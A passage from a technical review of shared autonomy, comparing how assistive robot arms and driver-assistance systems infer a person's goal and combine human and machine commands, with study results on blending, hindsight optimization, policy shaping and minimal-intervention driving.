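Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that a very erratic user with a familiar goal can look like someone doing a new task. This is a serious limitation for assistive robots, because the people whose movements are hardest to read may need the most help.

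### When the movements fit several goals

Many people with severe motor impairments can't use an ordinary joystick. Some use a head array, a headrest with three switches. In Gopinath and Argall's version, two switches move the robot arm back and forth along one axis, and the third cycles through seven control modes, such as up and down or left and right. This is tiring for the user and gives the software very little evidence of the user's goal. If two cups stand side by side at the same height, lowering the arm doesn't show which one the person wants.

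In Gopinath and Argall's solution, the software chooses the mode in which the user's next movement will reveal the most about their goal. With the two cups, that would be the left-right mode. The software simulates a movement in each available direction and predicts how the goal probabilities would change. A mode scores well if its movements would make one goal highly probable and create large differences between the goals' probabilities. The user can request this help by pressing a button and can switch modes afterwards.

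Eight people tested the system on a reaching task and a longer pouring task. With the head array, they pressed significantly fewer buttons than when they did all the switching themselves. With a joystick, they made fewer manual switches, but their requests for help offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly with either device. Users succeeded in 92.5% of trials with this help and 97.9% without it.

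It isn't clear that the saving came from better inference. The machine's share of control rose with its confidence, but the average share was 0.27 with the informative modes and 0.25 without them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some users also switched out of the suggested mode before moving the arm, so the software got no information about their goal from it.

### Goals that nobody listed in advance

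Objects in a home come and go too often for anyone to keep a robot's list of them up to date. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) uses a camera on the robot's wrist to build the list. "Zero-shot" means the system needs no training or demonstrations for a new scene. An off-the-shelf object detector counts the objects, a clustering program divides the camera's depth measurements into that many groups, and the centre of each group becomes a possible goal.

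The predictor is crude. It gives a weight of 0.7 to how close an object is and 0.3 to whether the joystick is pointing at it, so it is similar to the nearest-goal rule. Eighteen people did the same three tasks with the predictor, without assistance, and with the same assistance working from a list that the researchers supplied.

When the supplied list was complete, the camera system came within about eight seconds of the assistance that used the list, and was faster than unaided control. In another task, a helper kept adding bottles for the robot to put on a shelf. Both kinds of assistance were faster than unaided control in that task and did not differ significantly from each other.

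The third task put the target behind and between two other objects, and the supplied list included only those two. Assistance based on that list was worse than none. The robot kept steering towards the wrong objects, and one user complained that it was "stuck in an infinite loop". Average frustration on a seven-point scale was 5.3 with the incomplete list, 2.1 with the camera and 1.6 unaided. No user preferred the incomplete list. The comparison suggests that a crude predictor is more useful with the right list than with the wrong one, but the camera system also relied on the researchers to tell it where objects could go on the shelf and on the detector to count correctly.

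A list of objects also leaves out what the person means to do with them. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to list pairs of objects and actions. In the paper's example, a user moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. The jar may be closer to the laptop, but the user probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot. In Bayesian terms, the model provides a sensible prior, which a method based on distance alone lacks.

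CASPER runs the model several times in parallel and suggests an action aloud only if enough of the answers agree. The user accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key. Thirteen able-bodied people used it with a wheeled robot for tasks of two to five steps. They succeeded 88.9% of the time with CASPER, compared with 76.4% unaided and 45.0% with a Bayesian method. That method used only the distance from the robot's hand to each object, so the study doesn't show how well Bayes' rule would do with the common-sense knowledge CASPER uses.

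In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the current action, such as picking up an apple, from its purpose, such as putting the apple on a plate. A robot that takes over halfway through a task needs to know the purpose. They trained a vision-language model on 5,500 recorded robot episodes to describe both in ordinary words, without choosing from a list of options.

The model's descriptions were scored by how close they were in meaning to the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. For the purpose of an action, the model averaged 0.82, against at most 0.56 for six other models. Its score fell to 0.72 when neither description had appeared in training, still well above the others. At the start of an action, when the model had only the opening images and a record of completed steps, it already scored 0.78, and this rose to 0.85 near the end. The model therefore seems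 to rely mostly on the scene and the previous steps rather than the current movement. This probably works well when people use an object, such as an apple, in the usual way, and less well when they don't.

In five trials of each of five tasks on a real robot arm, people spent 35% less time controlling the robot by hand than when GPT-4o made the predictions. Tasks didn't always finish sooner, because the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator. The model also doesn't provide a reliable measure of its confidence, so a designer can't calculate which predictions are worth checking with the operator. In this system, the operator had to approve every prediction.

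Letting people say what they want may be simpler. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user names the task aloud and the robot makes the large movements by itself. It asks for help when it comes into contact with objects, where it is most likely to fail. The robot doesn't have to guess the overall task, but Belsare and colleagues note that many disabled people can't use spoken language to control a robot.

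### Helping without knowing the goal

A machine can also help someone without estimating their goal. *AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", proposes that the machine should increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings. For example, it could clear a path and let the person decide where to go.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures this ability by the mutual information between a person's actions and what happens later, which is how much can be learned about one from the other. Suppose a person has four possible moves and chooses each equally often. If every move leads to a different place, the move can be identified from the place, and the mutual information is 2 bits. If a jammed door makes two of the moves end in the same place, the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. A machine that maximizes this number will free the door without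 knowing where the person is going.

Much of the earlier work on empowerment measured the most influence a person could have under any pattern of behaviour. The 2024 paper measures the influence of what the person actually does, so unblocking a door they never try to use doesn't increase it. The machine therefore responds to the person's habits without estimating a goal.

This approach can't mistake A for B, and it doesn't use a list of goals that could leave one out. But *AvE* acknowledges that the approach cannot do better than a helper that knows the goal. In the two-goal example, the machine could move a box that blocks the way to both objects, but the user would still have to steer the remaining 6 units to B. The approach also can't tell good outcomes from bad ones. If a carer has locked a door for the person's safety and the person keeps trying it, a machine that follows this measure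 alone will have a reason to open it.

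## Combining the person's command with the machine's plan

Once the software has estimated which cup a user is reaching for, it still has to decide how to move the arm. The user's joystick command may differ from the machine's plan, but the motors can follow only one command at a time, so an arbitration rule determines how much each counts. The simplest rule averages the two commands. The alternatives are to choose the movement that best serves all the likely goals, or to use the person's command as an input to the machine's planning.

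### Averaging the two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa call the average policy blending and write it as

action = (1 − α)U + αP

Blending sends the arm to a weighted average of two positions, the one the user's command would send it to next and the one the machine's plan would. The weight on the machine's position is α, the machine's share of control, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the user's command would put the hand 4 cm to the left of a cup's handle, and the machine's plan would put it on the handle. With α at 0.5, the hand ends up 2 cm to the left of it. Blending therefore lets people succeed with less accurate steering, provided the machine has identified the right cup.

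Many older designs are blends with different settings of α. A system that gently pushes the arm away from obstacles keeps α constant, while one that takes over near the object switches α from 0 to 1.

Dragan and Srinivasa argue that α should depend on how confident the machine is in its prediction. Their experiment used a simple measure of confidence:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

Here, d is the distance to the predicted object and D is a cutoff. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0 at 40 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. The measure is crude because it rises whenever the arm gets closer to the predicted object, even if the machine moved the arm.

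A designer can choose how much control the machine gets at a given level of confidence. With a timid setting, α rises with confidence but levels off below 1, so the user always keeps some control. With an aggressive setting, the machine takes full control as soon as its confidence passes a threshold.

Averaging can also make the arm stall. If the user pushes right and the machine pushes left equally hard, an α of 0.5 leaves the arm where it is. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that the user can always escape the stall by giving a different command, except in contrived cases, such as a machine that cancels every possible command. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the new command will take the arm where the user wants it to go.

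A more dangerous failure occurs when both commands are good. Suppose a vase stands between the hand and the cup. The user steers along a path that would pass 20 cm to the left of the vase's centre, while the machine plans to pass 20 cm to the right. If the hand must stay at least 10 cm from the centre to clear the vase, any α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision, and an α of 0.5 sends the hand into the middle of the vase. A system that increases α gradually as its confidence grows may pass through that whole range.

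Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, attribute this failure to blending, which combines two independent decisions without evaluating the result. A collision check on the averaged command would protect the vase, but the arm would stop in front of it because the check doesn't determine which side the arm should pass on.

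### When aggressive help saves time

Dragan and Srinivasa's 2012 experiment was one of the first to test what makes blending work. Earlier findings had conflicted on how much autonomy users want. In one study, people preferred to click on a goal and let a simulated robot do the rest, while in another they preferred manual control for grasping objects. Dragan and Srinivasa suspected that the preference depended on how hard the task was and whether the robot had predicted the right goal.

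The participants were the eight students whose movements the researchers also used to compare prediction methods. Each student used both the timid and the aggressive setting on four kinds of task:

- The target was either within easy reach or at the limit of what the interface could reach.
- The robot either knew the right target from the start, or used the nearest-goal rule and started out wrong.

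Tasks took about 28 seconds on average. Hard tasks took 22.9 seconds longer than easy ones, and tasks with a wrong prediction took 30.1 seconds longer than tasks with a correct one. The aggressive setting was 19.4 seconds slower than the timid one overall, but that average is misleading because the robot was wrong in half of the tasks by design. When the robot was right, every user finished hard tasks faster with the aggressive setting, while easy tasks took about the same time with either setting. The timid setting was faster whenever the robot was wrong.

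From these results, the researchers estimated that aggressive help saves time overall if the robot is wrong in less than 16% of cases. This implies that a wrong prediction added about five times as much time as a right one saved (0.84 ÷ 0.16 is 5.25). The 16% figure comes from only eight people and would change with the robot and the task, but a designer could measure it the same way for another system.

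Users mostly preferred whichever setting was faster for a task. But when the task was easy and the robot predicted correctly, some chose the timid setting even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's motion under the aggressive setting without realizing that they were no longer steering. When the robot was wrong, users could regain control by pushing back.

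*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013), the journal version of this work, concludes that arbitration should take into account the robot's confidence in itself, its confidence in the user, and the particular user's characteristics. Confidence in the user means how easily that person could do the task alone, which a single threshold on the robot's confidence in itself does not take into account.

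### Acting on all the likely goals

Blending usually doesn't start until one goal is clearly more likely than the others, which may not happen until the hand has almost arrived. But some movements are useful before then. If two cups stand side by side on a shelf, the arm can move towards the shelf before the software has identified which cup the user wants.

Javdani and colleagues built this idea into their 2015 system by treating assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a model of a series of decisions in which the machine can't observe something important and has only probabilities for it. Here, the unobserved fact is the user's goal. The best solution would minimize the expected cost of the whole task, but calculating it is impractical for an arm that can move continuously in any direction. They therefore used an approximation, known as QMDP or hindsight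 optimization:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

The sum runs over all possible goals, and b(g) is the current probability of goal g. Q_g(x, a, u) is the cost of taking action a from position x when the user's input is u, then moving in the best way for goal g. The software looks for the action with the lowest average cost.

Suppose two cups are each 4 units ahead of the hand, with cup A 3 units to the left and cup B 3 units to the right. Both are then 5 units away. If cost is simply the distance left to travel, three possible next movements compare as follows:

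| Next movement | Distance left to A | Distance left to B | Average if A and B are equally likely | Average if A is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 unit straight ahead | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 1 unit towards A | 4 | 4.82 | 4.41 | 4.08 |

When the two cups are equally likely to be the target, the best move is straight ahead, which brings the hand closer to both. A blending system that waited for a confident prediction would give no help at that point. Once cup A is 90% likely, heading for A is better. If the hand were already midway between two equally likely cups, moving towards one would take it just as far away from the other, so the software would leave the choice to the user.

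With this approximation, the software never chooses an action just to find out what the user wants, because it evaluates each action as though it will learn the goal immediately afterwards. Suppose a small detour would put the arm where the user's next command was certain to reveal the right cup. In the full POMDP, the detour might be worthwhile because it would improve later decisions. The approximation treats all later decisions as perfect already, so the detour adds movement with no apparent benefit.

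Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable, and partly an advantage. Users give input throughout the task, so the software gets information without prompting them, and frequent tests by a machine frustrate people. The argument is weaker for someone who controls the arm with a few switches and can give input only occasionally. Gopinath and Argall designed their system for that situation. It picks the control mode that will reveal the most about the user's goal.

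### Speed and the feeling of control

The ten users in the 2015 study picked up objects faster with this method than with blending (p = 0.006) and used less joystick input (p = 0.021), but they did not prefer it. Their average rating was 2.90 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method). This wasn't statistically different from the neutral score of 4, so the study shows at most a leaning towards blending.

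The participants knew the new method was faster. One said it helped them do things a little faster but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own." The 2017 paper, which also reports this experiment, found that users felt significantly more in control with blending (p = 0.007). Some who preferred blending had often pushed against the new method's help, even though they finished sooner with it.

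The two systems also differed in more than their arbitration rules. The blending system based its confidence on distance, so it gave no help at the start, while the new method helped immediately. Users may have objected to the amount or timing of the help, and a blending system that started earlier might have bothered them too.

Javdani and colleagues then ran a larger study on a harder task, spearing a piece of food with a fork held by a robot arm. Users had to switch a two-axis joystick between three modes to control all six directions of movement and rotation. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed the data from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the method that acts on all the likely goals, and full autonomy, in which the robot also chose the piece of food.

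The method that acts on all the likely goals had a higher success rate than direct control (p = 0.021) and narrowly beat blending (p = 0.0498). It was faster than both (p < 0.001) and required fewer mode switches. Eight of the 22 people never had to switch modes with it.

Users again felt less in control than they did with blending, but this time they ranked the method above blending (p = 0.006). The hard part of the task, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start, when the software could rarely predict which piece the user wanted. The blending system took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level it needed to help, and it helped only 31% of the time. One user complained that "most of the hard work was done by me."

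The larger study therefore reversed the earlier leaning towards blending. People still seem to have cared about control, but accepted less of it in return for help with something difficult. This fits the 2012 finding that some users strongly preferred aggressive help on hard tasks when the prediction was right. However, users' rankings of the new method and direct control did not differ significantly, even though the new method was faster and more successful. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it ignored what people wanted to eat, and one participant said it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

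Keeping some human control can also improve the result. The camera sometimes misjudged where the food was, and some users managed to correct the fork by hand even though the software kept pushing it back to the wrong place. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should reduce its help when it detects such a struggle.

### Using the command to shape the plan

In *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots*, Yousefi, Chen and Sharf (2023) distinguish blending from what they call policy shaping. In blending, the robot receives a mixture of the person's command and the machine's plan. In policy shaping, the person's command goes into the planner, and only the planner's output reaches the robot.

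This arrangement can avoid the vase. Suppose the planner gives the path on the right a cost of 10, the path on the left a cost of 11, and the path straight through the vase a cost of 1,000. It then adds a penalty for disagreeing with the user, equal to the square of the difference between the two directions, with left as −1, straight ahead as 0 and right as 1. If the user steers left, the totals are:

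- left: 11 + 0 = 11
- straight ahead: 1,000 + 1 = 1,001
- right: 10 + 4 = 14

The machine goes left because the user's command outweighs the planner's slight preference for the right. The planner rejects the path through the middle because it evaluates the movement the arm will actually make.

The method of acting on all the likely goals also uses the user's input to choose an action, so Yousefi and colleagues count it as policy shaping. But the version Javdani and colleagues tested was simpler than this example. Its cost function ignored obstacles, and the arm in effect carried out the user's command plus the machine's preferred movement. Their experiments therefore don't show whether shaping the plan prevents collisions in practice.

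According to Yousefi and colleagues, policy shaping needs more computation, and users report feeling less comfortable with it even when they perform better. The discomfort may be reasonable, since the user no longer controls the motors directly. If the planner mistakes a hanging curtain for a wall, the user may be unable to make the arm push through it. With a timid blend, some of the user's command would still reach the motors.

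### When people adapt to the help

In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short (2024) tested whether people steer the same way with and without assistance. In a computer game, 24 people used the arrow keys to steer a spiked ball into moving bubbles. The ball could cross the window in less than a second. Participants played once with direct control, once with an equal blend of their input and the computer's, and once with the computer steering and using their input only to infer which bubble they wanted.

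Players popped more bubbles each time the computer's share of control increased, but they also changed how they played. With direct control, they described tactics such as moving along diagonals or lining up several bubbles. When they shared control equally with the computer, many aimed for a cluster and let the computer handle the details. Someone who steers towards a cluster may not have chosen a bubble yet, so software that treats every key press as evidence for one bubble will misinterpret the input.

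In a second study, Aronson and Short asked members of the public to pick up a cup with a robot arm whose assistance pulled it towards the wrong goals. The participants still reached the cup by correcting for the pull. This is encouraging for safety, because a bad guess about the person's goal need not ruin the task. But it also means that a high success rate doesn't prove the help was useful, since people may succeed in spite of it.

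A robot can also make use of people's willingness to adapt. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment on users who choose a poor goal, such as a bottle that is too heavy for the arm. The robot estimates how likely the user is to switch to the goal it is moving towards. It keeps heading for the better bottle if the user seems adaptable and gives way if the user insists.

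The robot makes this choice by weighing the benefit of the better goal against a penalty for each step on which it disagrees with the user. Suppose the better bottle is worth 5 points more, the robot loses 1 point for each step of disagreement, and the task takes ten steps. A user with a 50% chance of switching at each step will probably switch after about two steps, so insisting is worthwhile. With a user who never switches, the robot would lose 10 points by insisting, so it should go to the bottle they chose. Without the penalty, the robot would always ignore the user, because in this system only the robot's actions move the arm.

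In an experiment with 51 people clearing a table, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the user's preference, and users continued to trust it. The method assumes that the robot has correctly identified the better bottle. If it hasn't, it will steer its most cooperative users away from good choices.

### Showing people the machine's guess

People can correct a wrong guess sooner if they know what the guess is. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, added displays to the camera-based blending system from their earlier study and kept its inference and blending rules the same. Twenty-five people used it to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They tried direct control, assistance with no display, and assistance with each of four displays:

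- a box on a screen around the object the robot had inferred as the target;
- boxes around all the candidate objects, with a confidence score for each;
- a spoken name whenever the inferred target changed;
- spoken names and confidence scores for the likely candidates.

The robot's inferred goal matched the person's assigned goal for significantly more of the time with any of the four displays than with no display. The inferred goal also changed less often during a trial. The inference software was the same in every case, so these improvements came from people adjusting their steering after they saw or heard what the robot had inferred.

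The displays did not differ significantly on either measure, so a box around one object worked about as well as a full set of probabilities. For the simpler shelving task, 52% of participants preferred the screen with all the confidence scores, but for the cluttered sorting task only 16% did, and 48% chose the single box. Few people liked the longer spoken messages, and one said they were too distracting to let them concentrate on the task.

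Trust improved less consistently than steering. Only the single box during the sorting task increased it significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. In each task, 88% of participants preferred one of the four displays, while 4% preferred direct control for shelving and 8% for sorting. Some of the discomfort in the earlier studies may therefore have come from not knowing what the robot was about to do, as well as from having less control. Participants knew which display they were testing, which could have affected their ratings.

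### Sharing control with a pretrained robot model

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Developers train these models on large collections of recorded robot tasks, but the models often fail when an object is in an unfamiliar place. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets a person use a game controller to correct such a model while it runs.

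Their system doesn't infer the person's goal. When the person isn't giving a command, the model has full control. When the person steers, one of three rules sets the model's share, α:

- Takeover sets α to 0, so the person has full control of the arm's movement.
- Equal blending sets α to 0.5.
- Agreement-based blending sets α to 1/(1 + exp(−6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands.

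With the agreement-based rule, the model's share is almost 1 when both commands point the same way, 0.5 when they are at right angles, and almost 0 when they are opposite. A person can therefore regain control by steering against the model. Takeover doesn't combine the commands, so it is traded control that switches very quickly between the person and the model.

Fourteen able-bodied people tested the rules on two simulated tasks, and 13 of them also used a real robot arm to stack cups and to take a pen out of a cup. The simulated tasks came from a benchmark that changes the objects or instructions the model was trained on. Participants didn't know which rule was active.

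| | Model alone | Person alone | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success on the real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Workload in simulation (0–100) | – | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |
| Workload on the real arm (0–100) | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three rules had significantly higher success rates than the person alone, and people had to steer less than half of the time. In simulation, only the agreement-based rule was significantly better. Equal blending gave no improvement there, probably because one task required the person to steer against the model for a long time. With equal shares, opposite commands largely cancel out, causing the stall that Dragan and Srinivasa's formula allows. The study did not test whether the three rules' success rates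 differed significantly from one another.

The agreement-based rule can still send the arm into the vase. If the person steers diagonally left and the model diagonally right, their commands are at right angles, so the model's share is 0.5 and the arm goes straight ahead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending can cause such collisions. With the agreement-based rule, the person can back the arm out by steering against the model, but only if they notice the problem in time.

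For an experienced user, the main benefit was less work. On ten altered tasks in simulation, one expert succeeded 98.8% of the time alone and between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time with the three rules. The model alone succeeded 15.0% of the time. With the rules, the expert had to give input on only 10.8% to 30.0% of the steps, and successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds on average, compared with 46 seconds when the expert worked alone.

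The researchers also compared the agreement-based rule with ITPS and DynaGuide, two methods that shape the plan inside the model. Both use a diffusion policy, which generates a movement by starting with random noise and gradually refining it. ITPS steers the refinement towards a position a person has specified, while DynaGuide uses a second model to steer it towards a desired outcome. Across 34 simulated tasks, the agreement-based rule succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 66% for ITPS, 80% for DynaGuide and 45% for the diffusion policy alone. However, an expert was correcting the robot throughout the agreement-based trials, so the result doesn't show that averaging is a better rule than shaping the plan.

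Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who operated large joysticks and buttons with his shoulders. He was very experienced at controlling robot arms but had no training with the new system. In simulation, the assistance raised his success rate by 8.3% and reduced his task times by 16.9%. With the real arm, he was 15.5% faster and equally successful. He still ranked unaided control first in both settings, and with the real arm he rated the workload of unaided control at 27.5, lower than that of any of the three rules.

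## Cars that predict the driver and correct mistakes

The man who tested a robot arm at home preferred to work unaided. Most drivers also steer well without help nearly all the time and need it only in the few seconds before a crash. A car that corrects its driver should therefore leave good driving alone, which requires it to distinguish a mistake from an intended manoeuvre.

### Why a car needs to predict its driver

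Volvo's City Safety system checks for collisions without predicting what the driver will do, according to *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017). Below 35 mph, the software calculates the car's reachable set, which is every position the car could physically get to in the next half second. If a detected object lies inside the set, the software predicts a collision.

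At 35 mph, the set extends 7.8 m ahead. A car that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², needs about 15 m to stop from that speed, so it would still hit a stationary object 7.8 m away. Braking would slow the car to about 25 mph before impact, which would cut its kinetic energy by about half.

Half a second of warning helps much less at 70 mph, because braking would only slow the car to about 60 mph before the impact. To stop in time, the car would have to start braking 61 m away, so the software would need to predict about two seconds ahead. But in two seconds, a car that can accelerate sideways at 8 m/s² could move 16 m to either side, compared with 1 m in half a second. The set of positions it could reach would cover more than four lanes on each side and include most of the surrounding traffic, so the car would brake constantly. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues argue that at higher speeds the software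 has to predict what the driver is likely to do, which is a much smaller set of possibilities.

### Modes of driver intent

*Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy, 2015) divides driving on a two-lane, one-way road into three modes: keeping the lane, preparing to change lanes, and changing lanes. In the second mode, the driver has decided to move over and is waiting for a gap. Software that detects this mode can predict the lane change before the car starts to move sideways.

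To find out what drivers intended, the researchers had five people report their intentions while driving a motion simulator for two one-hour sessions. The drivers pressed a button when they began preparing to change lanes and a paddle when they began the change. Each driver made about 200 lane changes. On average, they pressed the button 2.7 seconds before the car left its lane.

The software then learned to identify the mode from the traffic within 50 m, using measurements such as the distance and relative speed of each vehicle. For one driver, the best classifier identified the correct mode 89.5% of the time on new data. Accuracy varied widely between drivers, and a single model trained on all five performed extremely poorly. People apparently differ so much in when they overtake that a car would have to learn the habits of its own driver.

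The model does not use data from the steering wheel or pedals, so that it could also run in a self-driving car. It assumes that drivers change lanes only because of the vehicles around them. It would therefore predict that a driver about to swerve around a mattress on an empty road will stay in the lane.

### The smallest region that holds most of a driver's paths

Knowing the driver's mode doesn't tell the software where the car will go. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues' 2017 method answers that question with an empirical reachable set, which is the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the driver's recorded paths. In symbols, the software looks for the region Δ that solves

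minimize size(Δ), subject to P(Δ) ≥ α

Here, P(Δ) is the fraction of recorded paths that stay inside Δ, and α is the share the designer wants to include. (This α has nothing to do with the machine's share of control in blending.)

Suppose a driver is recorded ten times while keeping the lane. Nine of the paths stay within 0.4 m of the centre, and one drifts 1.5 m to the left. A region that holds all ten paths has to be 1.9 m across at its widest point. With α at 0.9, the software can discard one path, and discarding the one that drifts reduces that width to 0.8 m.

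With more paths, the best ones to discard are harder to find. The method gives each path i a variable, bᵢ, which is 1 if the region must contain the path and 0 if the path may be left out. It then draws a left and a right boundary around the chosen paths and minimizes the area between them, while keeping the sum of the bᵢ to at least αN, where N is the number of recordings. Checking every way to discard four paths out of 100 means comparing almost four million combinations, which took 311 seconds, while the optimization took 0.04 seconds.

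The researchers collected 1,000 lane changes from ten people in a simulator and calculated separate predicted regions for keeping the lane and changing lanes. The paper describes distraction as a possible mode but gives no results for it. The next table shows how often a new path stayed inside the predicted region, and how large that region was compared with everywhere the car could have reached at its current speed.

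| Share of recorded paths included (α) | Keeping lane: new paths inside | Keeping lane: relative size | Changing lanes: new paths inside | Changing lanes: relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 36% | 84% | 89% |
| 90% | 72% | 28% | 68% | 57% |
| 70% | 53% | 16% | 66% | 38% |
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 48% | 25% |

A smaller region is more informative but misses more of what drivers do. If the car intervenes whenever the region overlaps an obstacle, it will brake needlessly when the region is too large and fail to prevent some crashes when it is too small. The best compromise is different for lane keeping and lane changes. For lane keeping, discarding the most unusual 10% of paths makes the region only slightly smaller and raises the share of misses from 2% to 28%. For lane changes, keeping 70% of paths instead of 90% shrinks the region by a third and barely reduces accuracy.

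A region built to hold 90% of recorded paths held only about 70% of new ones, so α does not guarantee how much future driving a region will cover. Some of the shortfall may come from the software misjudging the driver's mode, which the researchers name as the method's main weakness. They also note that the method tends to discard paths with extreme steering first, because those take up the most room. This is a drawback in a safety system, since an emergency swerve is one of the paths it most needs to predict.

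Those recordings came from people who were steering the car themselves. *Analysis of human steering behavior differences in human-in-control and autonomy-in-control driving* (Mai, Julius and Mishra, 2024) tested whether a standard model of steering still works when the automation is driving. One participant made 20 simulated drives on a straight road with ambiguous lane markings. In ten of them, the person's steering controlled the car. In the other ten, the software drove and used the person's steering only as a clue to where the lane was. The model's errors looked like random noise in every drive the person controlled and in none that the software controlled, so the model was missing something systematic about how the person steered when the software drove. One participant can't establish how people in general behave, but the result fits the experiments in which robot users changed their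 movements once they had help.

### Correcting the driver as little as possible

*CARPAL* (2020) uses predictions of the driver's path to make a yes-or-no decision about replacing the driver's command with a backup plan. Its predictor estimates the paths the driver might take, how good each would be, and how certain those estimates are. In simulated risky situations, this rule distinguished necessary from unnecessary interventions better than the methods it was compared with.

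A yes-or-no rule can make control switch abruptly between the driver and the machine. The alternative is minimal intervention, in which the car always takes the safe action closest to what the driver asks for. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) suggests that this approach suits driving better than assistive robotics, because lanes and traffic already restrict how a car can move. People who use assistive robots often care about how the arm moves as well as where it ends up, and accept interference less readily.

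Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017), in *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles*, developed a version at MIT. Ten times a second, the software plans the car's movements for up to nine seconds ahead. It chooses the plan with the lowest total cost, and the cost at each future time t is roughly

β × w(t) × (difference from the driver's command)² + (1 − w(t)) × (cost of the path)

The driver's command consists of the steering angle and the acceleration. The cost of the path is lower when the car makes smooth progress near the middle of its lane. The weight w(t) starts at 1 and drops to a tenth of its value every half second, and β is large, so the driver's command largely determines the start of the plan and hardly affects the rest. This lets the system work without predicting the driver. It follows the current command and assumes a sensible path afterward.

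The software enforces safety separately from the cost function. It rejects any plan that leaves the road, exceeds the car's physical limits, or has more than a set probability of hitting another road user, however much the driver might want it.

Suppose the driver in the opening case steers 4 degrees to the left, and any angle above 1 degree would hit the car in the next lane. The closest permitted angle is 1 degree, so the car edges over but steers no further. Averaging the driver's 4 degrees with a plan to go straight would give 2 degrees and cause the crash. If the next lane were empty, the car would follow the driver's steering.

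Schwarting and colleagues tested the system with a real steering wheel and pedals connected to a simulated car. In 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, the driver deliberately gave commands that would have caused crashes, but the car had no collisions. When an aggressive driver accelerated towards passing traffic, the car stopped, waited for a gap and then let the driver merge. With a calm driver, the car followed the commands almost exactly, even when the driver waited at the junction for longer than necessary.

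These are good results, but 50 trials without a crash are compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. The guarantee also depends on the software having accurate data about where everything is. In one test, the driver tried to steer through the edge of the road and the system blocked the move. It would also block a driver who headed for the verge to escape something the sensors had missed, because it could not tell the two cases apart. The researchers planned tests on a real vehicle, and Naser, Dorhout and colleagues describe a Toyota Prius that the MIT group converted into a research car for parallel autonomy.

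### Steering forces that the driver can feel

With parallel autonomy, a driver can turn the wheel one way and see the car go another. Haptic shared control avoids this by using a motor to push on the steering wheel, so the driver can feel and resist the push.

Several simulator studies have found that haptic shared control helps drivers. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) reports that Mulder and Abbink found in 2011 that drivers with 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle hit it 15.2% of the time with haptic shared control, compared with 21.2% when they steered alone. Another study found that drivers had to apply more force at the start of a lane change but still felt comfortable and in control.

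*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes a more difficult test, in which the automation makes a mistake. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, and the driver and the automation both steered. At some point in every assisted drive, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as though it hadn't detected the motorcycle.

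Each person made four drives with haptic shared control and four with traded control. With traded control, a light push on the wheel (0.2 newton metres) switched the automation off, and it came back on after the driver had relaxed for a second. With haptic shared control, drivers reacted sooner, needed less peak force, and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist.

Part of the difference in reaction times could come from how the researchers defined a reaction. They recorded one under haptic control when the driver's force first opposed the motor's, and under traded control when the driver's push switched the automation off. The better safety margin was a smaller effect, but it doesn't have this problem.

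After each drive, participants rated how well the car had understood their intentions, and they gave lower ratings the more their steering had conflicted with the motor's. To the researchers' surprise, people who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control. A driver's feeling of control may therefore be a poor guide to whether they will intervene in time. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community, and the two control systems were deliberately simple.

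### Describing the driver's intention in words

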